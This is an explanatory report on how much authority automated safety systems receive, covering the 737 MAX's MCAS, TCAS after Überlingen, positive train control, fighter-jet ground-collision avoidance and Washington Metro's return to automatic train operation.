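The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be about one in four. By December two crews had faced the fault; one had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help. If each crew's chance of failing had been only one in 100, the probability of a crash on either flight would have been about 2%. Neither crew had seen the directive, which the FAA was counting on to improve the odds. But the FAA had also taken the safe landing in Jakarta as evidence that an average crew with no warning could handle the fault.

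Officials gave several reasons for not grounding the MAX. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee that pilots were part of the system and that the agency relied on them to do certain things. Steve Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator after the crashes, testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. A spokesman said that such risk analyses tend to overstate risk because they are conservative, according to *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a Wall Street Journal story reposted by ProgramBusiness.

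The committee accused Boeing and the FAA of gambling with public safety. It considered the one-in-100 assumption far too optimistic because a Boeing test pilot had failed to respond in time. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the MAX at once. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior FAA leaders had known about the projection.

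Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. MCAS had its full authority on these aircraft too, because the FAA's directive had changed only what pilots should do.

### The grounding

By 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, regulators in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, China, Mongolia, Singapore, Malaysia, Oman and Australia had grounded the MAX. Airlines in Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Norway, India, Turkey and other countries had also grounded it.

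The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while other regulators grounded it. On 11 March it told them that it had no data to justify action. The next evening its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said that a review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had supplied data that would warrant a grounding. The other regulators appear to have placed the burden of proof on keeping the aircraft in service, treating two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months as reason enough to stop flying until someone could explain them.

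On 13 March, the FAA learned from satellite tracking that the Ethiopian aircraft had moved much as the Lion Air one had, and from a part in the wreckage that its flaps had been up, a condition for MCAS to operate. That afternoon the FAA grounded the 74 aircraft that US airlines operated and banned all others from US territory. According to the committee, it was the last aviation authority to act.

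### The terms of return

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after what Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. Boeing could not simply delete MCAS, because without it or an equivalent the MAX would still break the rules on handling. The FAA restored it with less authority:

| | Before the grounding | From November 2020 |
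|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | Both; MCAS stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Activations | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold |
| Limit | 2.5 degrees per activation, with no overall limit | 2.5 degrees in total for each such event, and never so far that the pilot can't control the nose with the column |
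| Sensor-disagreement alert | Only with an optional display | On every aircraft |
| Pilot training | No simulator session and no mention of MCAS | Ground and flight training that covers MCAS |

The new MCAS is fail-passive, like a two-channel autopilot. It shuts down if its sensors disagree. This is acceptable because pilots rarely need MCAS. Losing it makes the column feel lighter in a few unusual manoeuvres, while a false activation can crash the aircraft.

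The FAA also stopped relying on the crew to react quickly. It required the aircraft to remain safe after any foreseeable stabilizer failure, even if the pilots were slow to carry out the emergency procedure. A new review had found a very unlikely computer fault that could also move the stabilizer, so Boeing added a monitor to detect and stop the resulting commands.

FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and made every MCAS-related approval themselves. They analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. By the rule of three, even 4,000 hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,300 hours. The decision therefore rested mainly on engineering analysis, as the original certification had. This time the analysis covered the design that would fly, and a panel of experts who had not worked on the original certification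 checked it.

AINonline's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reported that, even after lifting the order, the FAA had to approve each US operator's revised training programme before the operator could carry passengers on the aircraft again. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions about when the aircraft could return.

### Boeing's right to certify new aircraft

Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA had allowed Boeing employees to issue these certificates on its behalf, but withdrew that right for the MAX in 2019. When the aircraft returned to service, the agency continued to issue the certificates itself and inspected each newly built MAX in person, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). In 2022 it also withdrew Boeing's right to issue certificates for the 787, because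 of production problems.

This would not have prevented the two crashes, because MCAS was a flaw in the design, and an inspector checking a finished MAX against that design could have found nothing wrong. The FAA still took much longer to restore Boeing's right to issue certificates than to let the MAX fly again. On 29 September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue them for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

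The alternating weeks also let the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they would probably have reported fewer problems. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that the findings were comparable. From 20 July 2026, it let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, while continuing its own inspections and audits of the production line.

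## Collision-avoidance systems that gained authority after accidents

MCAS lost part of its authority because it had caused two crashes. When a person makes the fatal mistake, an accident can lead people to give a machine more authority. This has happened with systems that keep airliners from hitting each other and trains from running through red signals. A similar system for fighter jets gained its authority because of a long record of pilots flying into the ground.

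### How two aircraft avoid each other

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup for when they fail. The US Congress required it on larger airliners after an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. European countries required it from 2000.

TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast the gap is closing. Dividing one by the other gives the time left. For two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 0.2 miles per second, that is

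7.1 / 0.2 ≈ 35 seconds

At cruising height, TCAS first alerts the crew to nearby traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft will pass too close vertically, it issues a resolution advisory, usually to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The designers allowed pilots five seconds to react. In the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft can climb or descend about 750 feet, so two aircraft that start at the same altitude can end up nearly 1,500 feet apart vertically.

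Vertical avoidance works only if the two aircraft move in opposite directions. When both carry TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio. The first to select a direction transmits it, and the other takes the opposite one. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses. A pilot who does the opposite of an advisory is therefore likely to climb or descend with the other aircraft.

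### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Germany's accident investigators describe the night in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by telephone. The last minute went as follows:

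| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS advisory to climb, as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advisory to descend, which the crew follows |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller misses the call |
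| 8 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided, killing everyone on board both.

The rules did not make clear whether a controller's instruction or a TCAS advisory took priority. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow advisories immediately.

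The same conflict had nearly caused a far worse accident in Japan 17 months earlier. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 with more than 400 people aboard to descend. Its crew obeyed him despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 descended on its own advisory. The 747 dived under the other aircraft at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people. Japanese investigators' recommendations did not reach the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) until a few weeks after Überlingen.

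In October 2002 the BFU urged ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, which took effect that November. The version in British law, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

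The BFU found that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. A rule that everyone must obey the controller would also have prevented it. But TCAS issues an advisory only after normal separation has begun to fail, and it can direct both aircraft at once. The controller did not know about either advisory, and his screen could not show the Boeing descending until 20 seconds before the collision.

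### From advice to an automatic manoeuvre

The new rule left pilots to fly the manoeuvre, and many fly it badly. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data covering nine million flight hours to class 38% of advisories as followed and 58% as ignored or flown in the wrong direction. Some crews were just slow to respond. The results were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of responses were still incorrect. A later analysis by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, cited in Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, rated 58.7% of responses correct, but only 33.7% for plain "climb" and "descend" advisories.

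If two crews respond independently at the 58.7% rate, the chance that both respond correctly is 0.587², or about 34%. One correct response is often enough, but the other crew can cancel it by maneuvering opposite to its own advisory.

Pilots get little practice with real advisories. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports 1,176 in a year, or about one per 7,700 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years.

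Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot to prevent what its *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) calls "excessive or incorrect crew reactions". The autopilot climbs or descends at the required rate, then returns towards the assigned height once the danger has passed. The crew watches and can take over at any time. The airline pilots' federation IFALPA accepted the idea on conditions. One condition in its *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* was that pilots should be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand, using the same displayed guidance.

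Crews have mostly let the autopilot fly the avoidance maneuver. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, they left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. The function is standard on those two types and on newer A320s and A330s, but airlines have been slow to add it to older aircraft. In September 2021, only about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were flying with it, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

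### Positive train control

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that the engineer driving the commuter train had been sending text messages. BTW Media reports that the signals had worked as designed. The NTSB also listed the lack of positive train control, a system that would have stopped the train before the signal, as a contributing cause.

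Positive train control does not drive the train, as automatic train operation does on some metros. An onboard computer tracks the train's position by satellite and receives signal and track information by radio. It then works out how far the train needs to stop. For a speed v and a steady braking rate a, the distance is

d = v² / 2a

A train moving at 60 miles per hour (26.8 metres per second) and slowing by 0.5 metres per second every second needs about 720 metres to stop. At twice the speed, it needs four times the distance. The computer warns the engineer as the train nears the last point at which braking can still stop it in time, and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't.

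An NTSB member wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013) that the agency had been calling for a system to prevent train collisions since 1970. Investigators learned little new from the 2008 Chatsworth collision about the technology or about inattentive engineers, but the collision made Congress willing to require railroads to pay for such a system. President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control on 16 October, 34 days after the collision. It covered main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous gases, and set a deadline of the end of 2015.

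Most railroads missed that date. They had to equip thousands of locomotives, install radio equipment along the track, and make one company's trains work with another's system. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. The system was working on all required lines, about 57,500 route miles, by the end of 2020.

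Congress decided within five weeks that a computer should be able to stop a train without the engineer's consent, but the railroads took twelve years to install the necessary equipment. During that time, speeding Amtrak trains derailed on curves in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people, and at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three. Investigators concluded that working positive train control would have prevented both derailments.

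### Fighter jets and the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task, or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. Such crashes account for 75% of deaths in the F-16, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by the Air Force Research Laboratory. A warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard.

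Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment to pull up because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 450 knots loses about 540 feet every second, so each extra second of safety margin would stop the pilot from using another 540 feet of height, perhaps in the middle of an attack. An unexpected pull-up could also cause a collision with a nearby aircraft. The designers therefore made doing no harm the first priority, not interfering with the mission the second, and preventing crashes the third.

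Tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, the failure rate was below about one in 560, which is good enough for an emergency, as with Garmin Autoland. That figure doesn't measure how often the system might pull up when there is no danger. Measuring that requires hours of ordinary and aggressive flying in which the system should stay inactive.

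The Air Force also had a financial reason to install it. One of its researchers, Mapes, estimated that each dollar spent would save $65 in replacement aircraft. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and moved to the F-35 in 2019. AFRL credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind. If that estimate is right, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths (0.75 × 0.98).

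Auto GCAS works without any action from pilots, though they can override it, according to Defence Blog. Researchers who interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's early service found that most trusted it, with some healthy scepticism, and that reports of saved colleagues strengthened their trust. They also found that a display symbol showing how close the system is to activating might have the side effect of changing how pilots fly.

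### Why regulators and operators accepted them

All three systems have a narrow task. A person does the ordinary work, and the system intervenes only when there is little time left to prevent a crash. People also had a clear record of failing at the same task, so a new system could improve on them without being perfect.

MCAS also had a narrow task and was supposed to act only in unusual manoeuvres. But it was not designed to correct a mistake that had been killing people, and a false activation pushed the aircraft towards the ground. When positive train control brakes by mistake, it usually delays the train. A mistaken pull-up by Auto GCAS can be dangerous, but it takes the aircraft away from the ground.

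### New ways to fail

A collision-avoidance system can also cause accidents that would not have happened without it. Überlingen is the strongest evidence for this objection, given the finding that the controller's order would have worked without TCAS. The software also could not recover once the Tupolev had descended against its advisory to climb. It could reverse its advisories only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction, a limit meant to prevent frequent reversals. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so TCAS issued no reversal. A new version, published in 2008, allowed reversals in more of these cases.

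TCAS also issues unnecessary advisories. It assumes that a climbing aircraft will keep climbing, even if the aircraft is about to level off safely 1,000 feet below another. In the Eurocontrol study, 65% of advisories were instructions to level off, which this situation commonly produces. Crews who often receive unnecessary warnings can come to doubt the necessary ones. Airbus responded with software that slows the climb earlier, before an advisory is triggered.

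TCAS also can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. Both aircraft had TCAS, but the business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found that some aircraft fly in Europe every day without full TCAS protection, with the system either out of service or set to give only traffic alerts.

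After these failures, regulators still require pilots to follow TCAS and have not returned final authority to controllers. Engineers have changed the software, and Airbus has made the autopilot fly more of the manoeuvre.

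## Driverless metros and the Washington Metro

Positive train control leaves the driving to the engineer and intervenes only to prevent an accident. On many metros a computer also drives, and some of their trains carry no staff. In Washington, computers drove passenger trains from 1976 until June 2009, when one train ran into the back of another and nine people died. Investigators traced the crash to the equipment that detects trains, which was failing regardless of whether a person or a computer drove. The operator, Metro, stopped automatic driving anyway and did not restore it on every line until June 2025.

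### Protection and driving

Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits. It continually updates the highest safe speed and brakes the train if the driver, human or computer, exceeds it. Automatic train operation drives the train, accelerating, holding a speed, and stopping at the platform.

A train can also run with a driver but without automatic train protection. In November 2024 a mechanic in Washington left the protection switched off in one cab of a train that later went into service. Five employees in three departments missed the mistake, according to *W-0389 Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station* (2025), a report by the system's safety regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission. The commission says the train carried passengers unprotected for nearly an hour and a half. The timeline in Metro's investigation suggests it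 did so for only a few minutes, because the first driver had used the cab at the other end, where protection was on.

The metro industry uses five grades of automation:

| Grade | Who drives | Staff on the train | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person, by sight | Driver | Most trams |
| 1 | A person, with automatic protection | Driver | Washington after the 2009 crash |
| 2 | A computer, between stations | Driver in the cab, who usually closes the doors and handles problems | London's Victoria line |
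| 3 | A computer | Attendant, who need not sit at the front | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | A computer | None needed | Lille; Paris line 1 |

### From one person on board to none

Before opening the Victoria line in 1968, London Transport tested automatic driving on a short stretch of the District line and, from 1964, on a quiet branch of the Central line. On the Victoria line, the operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train drove itself to the next station. The train needed a continuous coded signal from the rails and braked if the signal stopped. It had a crew of one, at a time when other Underground trains had both a driver and a guard. The line was an easy place to start because its passenger tracks lie entirely in tunnels and no other line's trains use them.

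That one person still watched for people on the track, checked the doors, and took charge in a breakdown. Lille, in northern France, opened a metro with no staff on board in 1983, so it had to cover those jobs in other ways. It put the whole line in tunnels or on viaducts, and walled off the platform edges, with doors that open only when a train is in place. Staff in a control room watched the line and could speak to passengers. Since an extra train needed no extra driver, Lille could run short trains about a minute apart at busy times.

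Paris opened a new driverless line, line 14, in 1998 and later converted its oldest, line 1, which dates from 1900 and carries hundreds of thousands of people a day. The operator, RATP, installed platform doors and new signalling while the line stayed open, doing much of the work at night. The first driverless trains started running in November 2011. Until the end of 2012 they shared the track with trains that still had drivers, so the signalling had to keep the two kinds from colliding.

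These operators made it much harder for anyone to get onto the tracks, so they did not have to show that a computer could spot a person there as well as a driver can. Closed tracks are the main reason metros could go driverless decades before cars could, and also why converting an old line is expensive.

### BART's overrun at Fremont

The San Francisco area's BART system opened in September 1972 with automatic driving and an attendant in the cab. BART had dismissed three engineers that March after they raised concerns about the control system. On 2 October a train approaching the end of the line at Fremont sped up when it should have slowed, ran through a sand barrier, and came down in the station car park, injuring several people. A faulty crystal in the train's electronics had turned a low-speed command into a high-speed one.

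Investigations after the crash also drew attention to a more general problem with the equipment in the track, which did not always detect a stationary train. California's regulator let BART keep its automatic driving but made it run trains much farther apart. For a time, a train could leave a station only after the one ahead had left the next station, so a train that the equipment failed to detect would still have empty track behind it. BART later added a computer check that treats a section of track as occupied until the train that entered it is detected in the next one.

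### The collision at Fort Totten

Washington's engineers designed their train control in the same period, without a check of that kind. They divided the track into electrical sections, called track circuits, between 39 and 1,565 feet long. In each section, a transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and cut off the signal, so a missing signal indicates a train. The design is fail-safe against most faults. A broken wire, for example, also cuts off the signal, so an empty section looks occupied and trains stop unnecessarily.

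The dangerous fault is one that makes an occupied section look empty. On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced a component of circuit B2-304, near Fort Totten station on the Red Line, and increased its transmitter power. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the circuit's electronics then produced a stray signal that the receiver accepted as the real one. Over the next five days, almost every train that crossed the section briefly disappeared from the control system.

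Metro's trains receive speed commands only from a track section that has detected them. As a safeguard, engineers designed the trains to brake to a halt when they receive no command. Most trains entered the faulty section, B2-304, fast enough to roll out of it before they stopped, and the system detected them again. On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 entered at about 25 mph, though it had permission for 45, because its driver had been slowing for a train ahead. At 45 mph it would have rolled more than three times as far. It stopped with its whole length inside B2-304, where the system could not detect it.

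A computer was driving the next train, number 112. At 4:56:41 pm, it received a command to stop. At 4:57:20, with no train detected ahead, the command changed to 55 mph and the train accelerated. Less than a minute later, it hit train 214 at between 44 and 49 mph. The operator and eight passengers died, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital.

The operator had pressed the emergency brake. A curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train, and tests showed that she could not have seen its whole rear until she was 470 feet away. If she had braked then, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph, and if she had braked three seconds later, at 44 mph. The NTSB also thought that she had probably come to trust the system, which had often stopped her train behind another and started it again.

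Controllers couldn't have warned her either. Each week, their computer produced about 3,000 alarms for track sections where a train seemed to disappear and 5,000 for sections that seemed occupied when no train was there. That averages one alarm every 76 seconds, and the display could return to normal without anyone acknowledging the fault.

Metro had also had a clear warning in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains, nearly causing two collisions. Engineers wrote a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed after Fort Totten had heard of it. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been malfunctioning since at least 1988. For much of the long period in which Metro had no crash of this kind, it therefore had a fault that could have caused one if a train had been moving slowly in the wrong place.

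### Why Metro stopped automatic driving

After the crash, Metro put every train under manual control and kept automatic train protection on, but this did not repair the track circuits. An operator driving train 112 manually would have received the same false permission to go at 55 mph, and train 214 was already under manual control when the system stopped detecting it. The NTSB found that track circuit B2-304 was failing to detect trains whether they were driven manually or automatically. It blamed the circuit's electronics and Metro's failure to use the better test everywhere.

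There was still a case for putting people back at the controls while nobody knew how many other circuits were faulty. A rough calculation from the investigators' braking figures shows how much an alert driver might have achieved. If the train was doing about 50 mph when its operator could first see all of train 214, its stopping distance under emergency braking was

470 × 50² / (50² − 24²) ≈ 610 feet

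Part of train 214 was visible from 1,180 feet. A driver who realised at once that it was stationary would have had more than seven seconds to spare. But drivers on a busy line often see a train ahead, and they normally expect it to be moving if they have a green signal. In a curved tunnel, they might not see it in time. Manual driving was a weak substitute for working train detection, and Metro mainly had to fix its circuits, maintenance, and alarms. In July 2009 the NTSB urged Metro to analyse its detection data continuously, so that the system would raise an alert if a train disappeared from the data.

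### Fifteen years of manual driving

Metro tried to restore automatic driving once before. METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014) reported a plan to start with six Red Line trains a day, outside rush hour, and extend automatic driving to the whole line by the following March. Metro later abandoned the attempt. Some official histories omit it, including a Metro investigation of a 2023 incident, which describes manual driving as the only approved method since 2009.

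Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) says that Metro put off the return to automation while it dealt with other safety problems. In January 2015, an electrical fault filled a tunnel with smoke and a passenger died. In October 2021, one of Metro's newest cars derailed, and the regulator ordered that whole series out of service. McMurray's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) reports that Randy Clarke, who now runs Metro, told the Associated Press that the Fort Totten crash had "paralyzed" its plans for further automation.

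Metro also got a stronger regulator. In 2009 it was overseen by a six-member committee, with only one member working on it full time. The committee could not compel Metro to act, and its members needed Metro's permission to inspect the tracks. The WMSC, which took over in 2019, can suspend service, order equipment off the tracks and impose fines. Metro also needs the WMSC's concurrence before starting passenger service on projects the WMSC selects for close review. Concurrence means that Metro has properly carried out its own safety certification process (WMSC, 2026), which is a narrower finding than that the equipment is safe.

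Some operators used automatic driving before it was authorized. In March 2023 one switched it on without permission, and the train passed the end of the platform at Innovation Center by one and a half cars. WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) says that the operator had been eating during the trip. The operator said they used the automatic mode out of curiosity and to rest their hands. The train had failed to pick up the signal that should have stopped it at the platform, which Metro had not yet tested for automatic use. A year later another operator ran an empty train automatically through seven stations, also out of curiosity. The trains still had the automatic mode, and only a rule barred operators from using it. Controllers' screens showed which mode a train was in, but no controller noticed in the first case.

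By 2024 Metro had strong reasons to want automatic driving back. WTOP's *Metro to begin transition to self-driving trains in December* (2024) reported that Metro expected it to save three to five minutes on an end-to-end trip, depending on the line. Metro also cited a 2022 review by other transit agencies, which found that automatic driving made the system safer. It later put the financial savings at about $7 million a year. Metro had already restored automatic door opening, one line at a time.

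### The return, one line at a time

The new permission was for grade 2, in which an operator stays in the cab to work the doors, make announcements and watch the track. Operators also drive by hand in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line.

| Lines | Metro's notice to the WMSC | WMSC's concurrence | First passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|
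| Red | 1 November 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 15 December 2024 |
| Green and Yellow | 14 and 31 March 2025 | 20 May 2025 | 23 May 2025 |
| Blue, Orange and Silver | 25 April 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 15 June 2025 |

The Red Line approval also let trains run faster. A 1986 rule had limited most lines to 59 mph, although the designers had allowed for up to 75. Raising the speed and automating the driving at the same time made it harder to tell which change had caused any new problem.

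Almost immediately, trains began overrunning stations, stopping beyond the marker at the far end of the platform. The Red Line had 133 overruns by late January, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). Other trains stopped short or entered stations above the 42 mph limit.

Metro first suspected the operators' use of two buttons, one that cancels a station stop and one that takes the train out of automatic driving. On 31 December it told operators not to touch the first, and to press the second only if the train lost its stopping signal or was still going faster than 20 mph with 150 feet to go. In February WMSC inspectors made an unannounced visit to a training class and found instructors teaching the new rules.

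Equipment problems also caused overruns. An automatic train begins its station stop about 2,700 feet out and passes over coils between the rails, each of which updates the distance left to run. The newest cars were falsely registering coils at Judiciary Square, which had more overruns than any other station. Metro began tests there with the manufacturer in April.

### The dispute over station overruns

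Metro had planned to start automatic driving on the Green Line on 13 April 2025, but in early April the WMSC refused to concur. According to the commission's minutes for May (WMSC, 2025), Metro had not adequately identified and dealt with the overrun hazard, and could not extend automatic driving beyond the Red Line until it did. The commission stopped the expansion without revoking permission for the Red Line, which continued to provide data while Metro worked on the fault.

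Metro made its case to its board that month in WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025). (WMATA is Metro's full legal name in initials.) Trains had stopped correctly on 99.97% of 674,249 automatic stops, and the number of overruns was falling:

| Period | Automatic trains, Red Line | Manual trains, whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
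| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April (three weeks) | 13 | 17 |
| Total | 212 | 90 |

Metro added that the fault was unrelated to train protection, that federal rules did not require it to report overruns, and that, as far as it knew, no similar agency counted them as safety events. Two unnamed agencies had success rates of 99.98%, almost the same as Metro's.

The WMSC was concerned that a train overrunning the platform could hit track workers or their equipment. If the train stopped with its doors in the tunnel, passengers might be unable to get out onto the platform in an emergency, and police might be unable to board. Metro answered that its methods for protecting track workers did not depend on how a train was driven.

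The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper, compared about 220 Red Line overruns between December and April with 144 on the entire system in 2023. Even that understates the difference, because the Red Line's automatic trains made only a small share of all stops. Metro's trains stop at stations about 1.15 million times a month, or some 4.2 million times over the period in the table. Taking away the automatic stops leaves roughly 3.6 million manual ones, so the rates were

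automatic: 212 / 674,249 ≈ 1 in 3,200

manual: 90 / 3,600,000 ≈ 1 in 40,000

Per stop, the computer overran about 13 times as often as human drivers did. Its success rate was 99.97%, compared with about 99.998% for human drivers. In the last three weeks, it overran about four times as often as they did, assuming a steady number of stops per day. The WMSC was right that automatic driving had made this hazard worse, and Metro was right that it was improving quickly.

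The comparison with other agencies is also less reassuring than it looks. Most of Metro's trains have eight cars and fill its platforms. One of the two unnamed agencies runs mostly eight-car trains into ten-car stations, and the other runs six-car trains into eight-car stations. With two cars' length of spare platform, a train can miss its stopping point and still open every door onto the platform, which may be why those agencies worry less about such misses.

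Metro's strongest safety claim was that no automatic train had passed a red signal since 15 December, while manual trains had done so three times. But this was too little data to show a difference. At the manual rate, one would expect about 0.57 such incidents in 674,249 stops, and the chance of seeing none would be

e^(−0.57) ≈ 57%

A clean record was therefore the most likely result even if the computer was no better than a human driver. The engineering argument is more convincing. An automatic train takes its speed from the signalling system, so it can't misread or forget a signal.

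The refusal also drew pressure from the Greater Washington Board of Trade, a business group. Its *Letter to WMATA and WMSC Boards Urging Dispute Resolution Process* complained of a years-long delay and asked for a formal way to settle such disagreements. Metro and the WMSC negotiated over the following weeks.

Metro updated the software on its newest cars, disabled the cancel button on the older ones, sent staff to ride with operators, and checked that they were following the new rules. The WMSC verified this work and concurred with automatic operation on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May. *Automatic Train Operations Update* (Sundaram, 2025), a presentation by one of Metro's signalling managers, reports that automatic trains there overran 28 times in the first nine days. The GW Hatchet described this early period as 37% better than the Red Line's. The share of correct stops was 99.97%,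 the same as the Red Line's over its first four months, so the new lines started at about the rate that had led the WMSC to refuse in April.

The commission nevertheless concurred for the last three lines on 12 June, 20 days after the Green and Yellow lines started. It required Metro to find the causes of the overruns and work on them, but it had never published an overrun rate that Metro had to meet. This allowed for faults that would show up only in service, but left both sides to argue about how much improvement was enough.

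### The record since June 2025

When the last lines switched to automatic driving, Metro said automatic trains had had no safety issues and no red-signal violations since December, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025). The claim of no safety issues holds only if overruns are not counted as safety issues. End-to-end trips on the Red Line had fallen from 70 minutes to 62.

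Overruns rose again after the Blue, Orange and Silver lines began running automatically. The WMSC describes the marked increase as an unintended outcome of the return to automatic driving. Metro now downloads data from every train that overruns to determine whether the car, the track equipment or the operator was responsible. The commission has approved each line separately and expects Metro to address the increase before applying for approval of systemwide use. Automatic trains already run on every line, but the WMSC had not given final approval when it published its report on 2025.

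The most serious recent collision happened just after midnight on 22 April 2026. A maintenance vehicle pushing a flat car hit the back of a passenger train standing at Metro Center station, according to WMSC (2026).

The next day Metro's board voted unanimously to develop a plan for a Red Line that could run with nobody in the cab. The project would cost nearly $1 billion, and the first such trains could run in 2033 at the earliest, McMurray reports. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program* puts new signalling first, then platform doors and sensors to detect obstacles, and only then a change in how staff run the line. Lille and Paris made much the same additions. The new signalling relies on radio links between the trains and the track, so years of good service from the present track circuits will provide little evidence of how well it detects trains.

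Experts from Copenhagen, London, Madrid and Honolulu reviewed the plan and agreed that the Red Line was the right place to start, according to WMATA (2026). Honolulu has run trains without drivers for three years, and its project director says automation has caused no crash or injury there. WTOP's *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (2026) reported that the union representing Metro's operators calls their removal premature. John Samuelsen, president of the national Transport Workers Union, objects that passengers on a stranded train would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. Platform doors don't help when a train has stopped between stations. Clarke says Metro would still need staff to respond to emergencies, but they would have to reach the train first, while an operator is already on board.

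## Automated trading in stock markets

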